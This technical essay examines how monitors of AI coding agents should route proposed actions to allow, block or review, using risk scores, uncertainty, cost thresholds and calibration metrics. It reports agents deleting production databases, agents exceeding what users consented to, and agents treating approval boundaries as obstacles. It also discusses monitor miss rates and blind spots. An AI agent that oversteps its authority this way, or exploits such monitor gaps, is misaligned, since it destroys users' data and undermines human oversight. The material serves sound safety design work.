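# Routing AI agent actions by a monitor's uncertainty or by its risk score

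## What an action monitor reports and what a risk score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that can act outside the conversation by using tools to run commands, edit files and send requests to other services. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the most familiar kind. By default, they used to stop and ask the user for permission before any consequential step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

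An action monitor is a model or program that takes over that approval step. It judges each proposed action before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a second checker, human or automated. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that such a monitor is now the default in Claude Code.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors produce a number. The monitor prompt in *HARDE* (2026), a system for detecting risky agent behaviour at run time, is typical. The model receives the user's request, the steps so far and the next tool call, and returns "allow" or "block", a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and a short reason. A risk score is the monitor's estimate of how likely an action is to be harmful or unauthorised. On a scale from 0 to 1, it can be read as a probability.

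A threshold turns the score into a decision. An early version of Codex's reviewer, introduced in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, could approve an action only when its risk score was below 80. The monitor in *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes when this drops below a limit that the user sets. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and by the scope of what the action affects, so a 1% chance of losing a company's data can score higher than a 50% chance of cluttering a scratch folder. Probability alone is easier to work with, because severity can then be counted separately as the loss from a mistake.

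Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor blocks 70 of the harmful actions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is 30% (30 of 100), and its false-positive rate is 1% (99 of 9,900). Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might block 90 of the harmful actions but also 594 harmless ones, for a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 6%. Harmful actions are so rare here that most blocked actions are harmless even at the higher threshold (99 of 169).

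Anthropic reports that its own monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Because there were so few of these cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

Two further measures describe the score itself and don't depend on the threshold. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If 200 actions have a score of 0.2, about 40 should turn out to be harmful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated yet give no information about individual cases. In the example above, a monitor that gave every action 0.01 would be calibrated in this way.

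AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking: it is the chance that a random harmful action gets a higher score than a random harmless one. If two harmful actions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful action has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving all five scores would not change the AUROC, even though each score, read as a probability, would be half as large.

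### How a score ends up in the middle

*Back to Basics*, a 2026 paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, includes a monitor prompt with two conflicting scoring instructions. The prompt defines a score of 50 as having "no idea" whether the agent did something suspicious, then suggests reading the score as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately. If one action in a hundred is harmful and the monitor has no information about this particular one, the probability is 1%, but the first instruction calls for a score of 50. A monitor with strong evidence on both sides might also answer 50, so the score doesn't show whether the monitor lacks evidence or has conflicting evidence.

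There are at least four situations in which "I can't tell" would be the accurate report.

The monitor's input may not show what an action does or where its details came from. Anthropic, for example, deliberately strips the agent's own messages and all tool outputs from its monitor's input, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text from a hostile web page can lead the monitor to a bad decision. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or made it up.

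**Unclear policy.** The rules may not settle a case even when all the facts are available. For example, whether posting a debugging script to a public code-sharing site is a leak depends on what the organisation counts as confidential. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) had two language models label agent steps as "execute", "ask" or "refuse" using a written list of fourteen patterns, and still had to arbitrate where the models disagreed. Human reviewers can also disagree about risk.

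Chen and colleagues object that a safe/unsafe label merges the question of whether an action is harmful in itself with the question of whether it is appropriate given the user's context. The second question seems harder in practice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. OpenAI keeps the two questions separate. According to its *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough user authorisation. Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) lists a separate output field for that authorisation, which can be "unknown".

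An action may be unlike anything in the monitor's training or testing. The monitor that Chen and colleagues trained was right on 91% of test steps from familiar sources and 85% of steps from an email service they had held back. On the email service, it flagged 16% of the steps it should have let through, up from 5%, and let through 8% of the steps it should have flagged, also up from 5%. The second increase matters most here because it means a monitor can wrongly give an unfamiliar action a very low score, such as 0.03, rather than a middling one.

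### Doubt that information would remove

The literature usually divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the event itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin flip, where more data would not improve on a forecast of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it.

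Both kinds can produce the same score. Imagine two versions of a monitor, equally plausible given the training data. If one gives an action a probability of 0 and the other gives it 1, their average is 0.5 and the uncertainty is all epistemic, since learning which version is right would settle the matter. If both say 0.5, the average is again 0.5, and the uncertainty is all aleatoric. The usual formula expresses this as

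total entropy = average entropy of each version + information still to be gained from knowing which version is right.

Entropy here measures uncertainty in bits. The sum is 0 + 1 in the first case and 1 + 0 in the second, so anyone who receives only the 0.5 cannot tell which case it was.

The division is less clean than the formula suggests, because whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what information is available. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) observe in *Position* that an ambiguous request looks irreducibly uncertain only until the system can ask a question. Young (2026) proves a related point in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the proof, all the training cases come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the case to predict lies in another, where the label equals a hidden bit. A full bit of uncertainty remains no matter how many cases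 are added from the first region, while one observation from the second removes it.

Thousands more logged examples of a command would improve a monitor's estimate of how often users want that command, but they would not show what a particular user meant by a particular sentence.

### Four example actions

The scores in this table are illustrative, but the situations are ordinary ones for a coding agent.

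| Action | Risk score | What the monitor knows | What would settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine test run | 0.01 | The user asked for a bug fix; the command runs the project's own tests | Nothing further needed |
| Plain deletion of production data | 0.97 | The command names the live database; nobody asked for a deletion; there is no undo | Little doubt to settle; only an explicit instruction from the user could change the verdict |
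| Script with hidden contents | 0.5 | The script's file name and the command that runs it | Reading the script |
| Force-push after "clean up the PR" | 0.5 | The exact command, its effect and the user's words | Asking the user |

Deletions like this have happened. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes an agent that reportedly deleted a live company database, with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on all changes. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cites the founder of the software company PocketOS, who said that in April 2026 another agent erased the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider. The danger is not always obvious in advance. An agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, and the command the monitor sees may contain no sign that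 the resource is shared.

The hidden script is a case of missing facts. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the monitor can read and judge its text in the record of tool calls. But a monitor that receives no file contents can't see the text of a script that was already on disk. This can be fixed without involving a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that the Codex reviewer can run read-only checks to gather missing context, although it rarely does. Reading the file may not be enough, since a script can download and run another one.

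Whether to allow the force-push depends on whether the user gave permission for it. A pull request, or PR, is a set of code changes awaiting review, and a force-push overwrites the shared copy of a branch with the agent's version, which can destroy other people's work. "Clean up the PR" could include a force-push or could mean fixing the formatting. Anthropic gives this phrase as an example of apparent consent that does not name the dangerous step. A stronger model might interpret the conversation better, since *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that more powerful models were better at discerning what users intended. But if the user never made the intention clear, only the user can clarify it. The two actions with a score of 0.5 therefore need different second checks, and the score doesn't indicate which check each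 one needs.

### The agent's own confidence

The agent's confidence in an action is separate from the monitor's uncertainty about it. An agent may be unsure whether the tests will pass, while the monitor has good reason to think that running them is harmless. With the hidden script, the agent may be rightly confident because it has read the file, while the monitor has only the file's name. With the force-push, the agent may be quite sure that this is the way to tidy the branch, but that doesn't show whether the user would agree.

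Anthropic calls this last pattern overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It may not hesitate at all, which would leave no hesitation to detect. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for having a separate reviewer. They say that optimising an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

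In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose building agents that pause on their own when a required detail is missing, when they cannot verify the current state, or when they lack authority for a commitment. For example, an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah and how much. They also argue that current benchmarks reward agents for guessing in such cases, which is a reason not to rely on the agent's pause alone. An agent's stated confidence is not a dependable guide either. In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

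An agent's internal signals can still help a monitor estimate risk. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tried to predict an agent's next bad action in a text game with added opportunities to cheat. An internal signal associated with cheating gave an AUROC of 0.565. The agent's token entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, gave 0.601, and combining all the internal signals with context gave 0.667. For outright cheating, the cheating signal alone reached 0.769, and the full combination did no better. These results are modest, and they measure risk rather than how likely the monitor is to be mistaken.

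A monitor can report its confidence separately from its assessment of risk. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one that returns a verdict, a risk level and a confidence between 0 and 1 as separate fields. If a component fails, the monitor returns "review" with a confidence of at most 0.3, so that a crash is not mistaken for evidence of danger.

A designer who has both a risk score and an uncertainty signal must choose which one to use for routing actions. Routing by risk score escalates actions that score between the "allow" and "block" thresholds. That catches the hidden script and the force-push, but lets through the strange action with a score of 0.03. Routing by uncertainty might catch the strange action too, if the signal responds to strangeness, but it might also take up a reviewer's time with doubts the reviewer can't resolve.

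## Choosing between allowing, blocking and review

In statistics, allowing a classifier to decline to classify uncertain cases is called the reject option. C. K. Chow developed the idea in papers published in 1957 and 1970, the first of which was about character recognition. A machine that can't distinguish a 3 from an 8 can send the character to a clerk, but clerks cost money, so the designer needs a rule for when to do it.

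### Chow's rule

Chow assumed that the machine knows the true probability of each possible answer. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. The expected loss from giving the most likely answer is the chance that it is wrong, so rejecting is better whenever that chance is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two possible answers. If these are "harmful" and "harmless", and p is the probability of "harmful", the machine answers "harmless" when p is below c, answers "harmful" when p is above 1 − c, and rejects everything in between.

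With a rejection penalty of c = 0.2, the machine rejects cases between 0.2 and 0.8. This band is centred on 0.5 only because both mistakes carry the same penalty. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that c has to be below 0.5, since a random guess has an average penalty of 0.5 and would otherwise be better than rejecting.

Lowering c produces more rejections and fewer errors, but with diminishing returns. A case at the edge of the band has a chance c of being wrong, so rejecting it prevents c errors on average. Preventing one error therefore takes five extra rejections at c = 0.2 and twenty at c = 0.05. The general result, given by both Chow and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), is that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold.

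All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A monitor's risk score is always an estimate, so the same problem affects every threshold below.

### Coverage and selective risk

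*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a classifier with a reject option as a pair of functions. One gives an answer, and the other determines whether to use it. Coverage is the share of cases in which the answer is used, and selective risk is the average loss among those cases. If a monitor decides 900 of 1,000 actions by itself and gets 18 of them wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%.

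The second function can also check whether several classifiers agree, instead of applying a threshold to a score. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse this approach for the case where the labels contain no noise and one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all the training data, and answers only when all of them agree. Since the perfect candidate is among them, a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of rejected cases shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. There is no such general guarantee for infinitely many candidates, and in some cases a learner that must make no errors has to reject everything.

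If one of the candidates is perfect, no strategy that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage than the one that selects by disagreement. A perfect candidate is unlikely for judging agent actions, where even the human labels are in dispute. The result still shows that the best cases to send to review needn't be those with middling scores.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also distinguish three goals a designer might have. The first is to assign a penalty to each rejection and minimise the total penalty from errors and rejections, as Chow did. The second is to cap the selective risk and reject as few cases as possible. Conformal methods, covered in a later section, can attach a statistical guarantee to such a cap. The third is to cap the number of rejections and make as few errors as possible on the remaining cases, which suits a team of reviewers who can read only 200 actions a day.

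### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives one pair of values for coverage and selective risk. Plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) summarises how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and lower values are better. The formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) is simple enough to apply by hand. It involves ranking the cases from most to least confident, computing the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averaging the results.

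If only the fourth most confident of five judgements is wrong, the error rates among the most confident one, two, three, four and five judgements are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5. The AURC is their mean, 0.09. If the wrong judgement were the least confident, the AURC would be 0.04, the best possible with one error in five. If it were the most confident, the AURC would be 0.46. Ranking at random gives 0.20 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

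AURC gives heavy weight to the top of the ranking. Moving the error from first place to second cuts it from 0.46 to 0.26, while moving the error from fourth to fifth cuts it only from 0.09 to 0.04. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats this as a defect and proposes dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases. On the same five judgements, the resulting average falls by 0.04 each time the error moves down one place.

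The curve is more useful than AUROC for comparing monitors because it shows how much work each monitor passes on. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that this matters because each low-confidence case goes to a bigger model or a human expert, so coverage directly determines the running cost. But the usual version of the curve counts every error equally, while an action monitor's two kinds of error, allowing a harmful action and blocking a harmless one, differ greatly in severity.

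### The three-way rule

Suppose that allowing a harmful action costs 100, blocking a harmless one costs 5, and a review costs 1 and always finds the truth. (Real reviewers make mistakes, which the section on human review takes up.) If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the expected costs are

allow: 100p  block: 5(1 − p)  review: 1

Allowing has a lower expected loss than review when 100p < 1, or p < 0.01, and blocking does when 5(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.8. Actions with p between 0.01 and 0.8 go to review.

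| Harm probability | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.02 | 2 | 4.9 | 1 | Review |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Review |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

Surprisingly, the action in the second row belongs in review even though the monitor judges it 98% likely to be safe. A 2% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 2, which is greater than the loss from reviewing the action.

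When one kind of error is worse than the other, it is a mistake to choose actions for review by how close their scores are to 0.5, as is common, even though the monitor is least sure about those nearest 0.5. A band centred on 0.5 that included the action at 0.02 would extend to 0.98, so reviewers would also get every action between 0.8 and 0.98, and these are better blocked. The shortcut also sets the wrong priorities when reviewers are scarce. Review reduces the expected loss by 1.5 for an action at 0.5, but by 3.75 for one at 0.05. The reduction is largest at a score of about 0.048, where a monitor with no reviewer would switch from allowing to blocking.

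In general, if a miss costs M, a wrongful block costs B and a perfect review costs r, the monitor should allow an action when its risk score is below r/M and block it when the score is above 1 − r/B. The review band between these thresholds disappears if r is more than MB/(M + B), which is 4.76 with the costs above. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) gives fuller formulas, with a separate cost for each of the three choices under each of the two possible truths. With the numbers used here, those formulas give the same thresholds of 0.01 and 0.8.

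Medicine has used a rule like this for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and orders a test if it is between them. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable and how dangerous the test is.

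### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule needs the actual frequency of harm, and a raw score can be a long way from it. The earlier example had 10,000 actions, of which 100 were harmful. Splitting them by score gives three groups:

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Cost if all allowed | Cost if all blocked | Cost if all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 9,306 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 46,530 | 9,316 |
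| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 495 | 3.9% | 2,000 | 2,475 | 515 |
| Above 0.8 | 70 | 99 | 41% | 7,000 | 495 | 169 |

Reviewing the top group costs less than blocking it (169 against 495) because only 41% of its actions are harmful, although the scores taken at face value would favor blocking. The best policy for these three groups is to allow the first and review the other two, for a total cost of 1,684. Blocking actions that score above 0.8 and allowing the rest costs 3,495.

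In this example, the policy with fewer errors has the higher loss. Blocking above 0.8 makes 129 errors (30 misses and 99 wrongful blocks), while allowing everything makes only 100. Yet allowing everything results in a loss of 10,000, almost three times as much. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy often fails as a measure when one class is rare, and recommends evaluation metrics that can accommodate other losses. For an action monitor, that means plotting loss against coverage.

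### How severity and reversibility move the band

The 100 for a miss is an average over very different accidents. In the next table, a review still counts as 1, and the other figures vary with the action.

| Action | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrongful block | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a scratch file | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The standard case above | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
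| Deleting a live database that has no backup | 10,000 | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Applying a fix during an outage | 100 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The damage from a miss affects only the lower threshold, and the harm from a wrongful block affects only the upper one. Being able to undo an action raises the lower threshold. For example, if restoring a backup reduces the damage from 100 to 10, the monitor can allow anything below 0.1. If the agent has an equally good and safer way to do the job, a wrongful block may be no worse than a review. The review band then disappears, and the monitor should block whatever it would otherwise have escalated.

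Liu and colleagues show how far apart the bands can be with an example of oil companies that can drill, decline or investigate further. They calculate thresholds for several kinds of field from assumed revenues and costs. For one kind, companies should investigate further when the probability of oil is between 0.25 and 0.38. For another, they should do so only when it is between 0.62 and 0.65. If the probability is 0.35, a company should therefore investigate the first kind of field further but decline the second.

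Some agent systems include the severity of an error in the routing decision. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability of an error by its consequence, and does not allow the action to be executed directly if the product is above a threshold. The consequence starts from a fixed severity for each tool, based on facts an auditor can check, such as whether the tool can write data or transfer money. It then increases with the size of the action, such as the number of records affected.

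Unlike the table above, *CASEL* uses reversibility to determine which options are available. For example, a trial run in a sandbox is available for reversible changes and for tools with a dry-run mode, but never for an irreversible commitment. Human approval is available for irreversible actions and for those whose damage someone can repair afterwards. This seems sensible, because a penalty of 10,000 in a formula might lead to a very low threshold, but the system couldn't infer from it that a trial run is impossible.

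A cruder rule is common in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating an action if its predicted chance of success is too low, if it is irreversible, or if it exceeds a spending limit. Under this rule, a person must review every irreversible action, however safe it looks. Sending an email is irreversible, so a person would have to review even an email with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.1, and the review costs ten times as much.

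Unnecessary reviews also make the necessary ones less reliable, because people who see too many prompts approve them by reflex. To avoid this, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying fixed rules that always block some actions and always allow others, so that people review only the rest.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) divides failures into those whose harm can be measured in a defensible common unit, such as a refund issued in error, and those that people can only rank by severity, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. The first kind goes into the sum of expected costs. For the second, the designer sets a maximum probability that the system must respect before anyone compares costs. If the limit is one serious disclosure per 100,000 requests, the review band has to widen until the system meets it, even if the cost calculation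 alone would allow the additional actions sent to review.

Abbas and colleagues also point out that the operator has an interest in all of these numbers, since low losses and loose limits make more deployments look acceptable. They count harm to users and third parties as part of the loss, and think the operator shouldn't set the figures alone. The thresholds in this section are only as reliable as the values of 100, 5 and 1 used to calculate them.

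### When a second number adds nothing

Suppose that p is calibrated and already reflects all the information available to the monitor about the action, that the costs are fixed, and that the reviewer is equally good on every case. Then the expected cost of each choice depends only on p, so an uncertainty signal cannot improve the decision.

This holds whether the uncertainty behind p is aleatoric or epistemic. If two equally credible versions of the monitor put the chance of harm at 0 and 0.04, allowing the action has an expected loss of 2, the same as if both put it at 0.02. Reviewer mistakes move the thresholds, but they are still thresholds on p if the error rates are the same for all actions.

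Requiring p, the monitor's estimated probability of harm, to take account of everything is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. A monitor can be calibrated even if it gives every action the same score. Almost any second signal would help such a monitor, but only because the signal carries information about harm, so the natural fix is to use it to improve p.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states a similar condition for agents that decide when to offer help. Deciding by whether a probability crosses a fixed threshold is guaranteed to be optimal only if the value of acting consistently rises or falls with that probability, and the action's other features are fixed or properly averaged out. For an action monitor, the feature most likely to vary is what the reviewer can find out.

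### The value of review

Two actions can both have p = 0.02 but differ in how much a reviewer can learn about them. Suppose the first runs a script already on disk, which the reviewer can open to see exactly what it does. The second downloads a program from an outside server and runs it immediately. The server may send something different each time, so the reviewer can learn nothing that the monitor didn't know.

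Without review, the best choice for either action is to allow it, with an expected loss of 2. Reviewing the script removes that loss but adds 1 for the review, so the total falls to 1. Reviewing the download also adds 1, but leaves the reviewer with the same 2% probability and the same best choice, so the total rises to 3.

No rule based on p can tell these actions apart. If 1,000 actions have p = 0.02 and review is useful for half of them, allowing them all gives an expected loss of 2,000. Reviewing them all gives the same loss, because the 500 useful reviews reduce it by as much as the 500 useless ones add. Reviewing only the actions where review is useful lowers the loss to 1,500.

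The difference between the two actions is the value of review, which is the expected cost of the best decision now minus the expected cost of the best decision after the review, leaving out the price of the review itself. With the costs used here,

value of review = min(100p, 5(1 − p)) − average of min(100q, 5(1 − q))

where q is the probability of harm once the reviewer has looked, and the average runs over everything the reviewer might find. The monitor should escalate when this value is greater than the price of a review. For the script, q ends up as 0 or 1, the second term is 0 and the value is 2. For the download, q stays at 0.02 and the value is 0. If every review is perfect, the second term is always 0 and the rule reduces to the band from 0.01 to 0.8.

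Reviews that reveal part of the truth fall between these extremes, and they can be worth less than they seem. Suppose a review of an action at 0.02 will move the estimate to either 0 or 0.04, with equal chances. Allowing is still better than blocking at 0.04 (an expected loss of 4 against 4.8), so the review can't change the decision and its value is 0. Now suppose the review will move the estimate to 0.1 one time in five and to 0 otherwise. Blocking is better at 0.1, with an expected loss of 4.5. The average loss after review is 0.9, down from 2 without it, so the review is worth 1.1, just enough to justify the loss of 1 from reviewing.

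Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026), which traces the concept to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work, uses it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. The agent compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result after each possible answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses the same reasoning to choose among acting, gathering evidence, asking the user and escalating to a person. A trained controller predicts the outcome of each option. A later section covers how well such learned predictions work.

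The definition assumes that whoever receives the information makes the best use of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) stresses that people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight, so the benefit can be smaller in practice.

An uncertainty signal is therefore useful for routing to the extent that it tracks the value of review, which depends on whether the reviewer can resolve the uncertainty. The monitor might report high uncertainty about both the script and the download, since it has no access to the contents of either. Routing on that uncertainty alone would send both to review, and half of that effort would be wasted because the reviewer can resolve only one of the two cases.

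### Comparing with random abstention

A monitor that abstains more will make fewer mistakes, even if it abstains at random. Suppose a monitor is wrong about 100 of 1,000 actions. If it hands over a random 300 of the 1,000, it will make only about 70 mistakes, but its error rate on the remaining 700 will still be 10%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that random rejection gives a flat risk-coverage curve at the overall error rate. A fair test therefore compares the monitor with random abstention at the same coverage. An equivalent test is whether the precision of its abstentions, meaning the share of handed-over cases it would have got wrong, is higher than its overall error rate. If it isn't, the signal is no better than chance at picking out the monitor's mistakes.

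Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, applied this test to agents that answer questions by calling simulated tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. A rule-based monitor withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. Gurram ran three small open-weight models on 300 tasks each, with and without the monitor:

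| Model | Share of answers withheld | Precision of abstentions | Base error rate | Wrong answers with monitor | Wrong answers with random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 39.0% | 37.3% |

The last two columns are shares of all tasks, with withheld answers counted as not wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor did worse than withholding the same number of answers at random. It cut wrong answers from 55.3% of tasks to 31.3%, which looks like a success on its own, but random withholding would have cut them to 24.7%.

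On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor did somewhat better than chance. It reduced wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%, while random abstention reduced them to 37.1%, so about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which tasks to abstain on. The useful rule was the one about tool errors, which had a precision of 0.85. The rule about unsupported numbers had a precision of only 0.24, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates.

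Gurram documents a serious weakness in these results. The labels for the three open-weight models come from a text-matching shortcut that agreed with human annotators no better than chance, so the exact precisions are unreliable. A stricter check, available for GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with what the tools should have returned. By that check, the apparent advantage disappeared. Of the 186 answers withheld, 100 would have been wrong, whereas withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of that gap is noise, since two identical runs of the model disagreed on about 15% of labels.

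The study also concerned wrong answers, such as a wrong temperature for Mumbai, rather than dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. Its test still applies to dangerous actions, and a decent risk score should pass it easily. In the example with 10,000 actions, the 684 with scores of at least 0.5 include 90 of the 100 harmful ones, while a random 684 would include about 7. An uncertainty signal has to do better than the risk score, because a designer who already has that score could use the same 684 reviews on the actions it picks out.

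## How a monitor's uncertainty is measured and how far it can be trusted

An uncertainty signal should show how likely the monitor's verdict is to be wrong. A designer can derive one from a number the monitor writes, the probabilities it assigns to its own words, its agreement with itself or with other models, its internal activations, or the distance between an action and past ones. A good signal needs both calibration and error ranking, and a signal can have one without the other.

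### Calibration and error ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all verdicts in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

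Error ranking is the chance that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. This is also an AUROC, but it compares right verdicts with wrong ones instead of harmful actions with harmless ones. Suppose two monitors each judge 100 actions and get 80 right:

| Monitor | Confidence on the 80 right verdicts | Confidence on the 20 wrong verdicts | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
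| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

Monitor A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose what to review. Although Monitor B is badly calibrated, sending everything below 0.9 to review would catch all 20 mistakes and nothing else.

Real models can resemble monitor B. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Its estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved about 5% of the conjectures it gave a 50–59% chance, and 38% of those it gave an 80–89% chance.

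Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose open-weight models on about 1,400 items from seven content-safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled cases. The most overconfident model, Llama-3.1-8B, needed a constant of 9, which turns a score of 0.999 into 0.68. The correction cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but didn't change the order of the scores, so the same items would still go to review. Rescaling couldn't help monitor A, because its scores are all the same.

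Hu also measured each model's error rate on the verdicts that remained after the least confident half went to review. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking (0.127), but its error rate fell only from 32% to 25%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE (0.168), and its error rate fell from 17% to 8%. A designer who picked the model with the lower ECE would have had three times as many automated errors.

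ECE can also hide where the errors are. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged almost everything. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) recommends using the Brier score as the target and ECE only as an alarm, because a high ECE proves that something is wrong, but a low one doesn't prove that the signal uses the available evidence.

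### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a monitor's confidence is to prompt the monitor to add a number from 0 to 100 to its verdict. A program then reads the number from the reply. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any model.

A weakness of using a monitor's stated confidence is that it depends partly on how the prompt asks for it. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. One version of the prompt warned every model, whatever its record, that it had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations". This warning lowered calibration error by about four percentage points on average.

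A small model's stated confidence may not be useful. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. This matters because a cheap monitor that checks every action is likely to be a small model.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the monitor answers "yes" or "no" to the question "Is this action harmful?", a program can read the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the rescaled probability of harm is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation.

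For a yes/no monitor, the probability p that an action is harmful is already a risk score. The monitor's confidence in its verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p, so its least confident verdicts are those with p closest to 0.5. Routing by this confidence therefore adds no information beyond p. It also centres the review band on 0.5, which is a mistake when missing a harmful action does far more harm than wrongly blocking a safe one.

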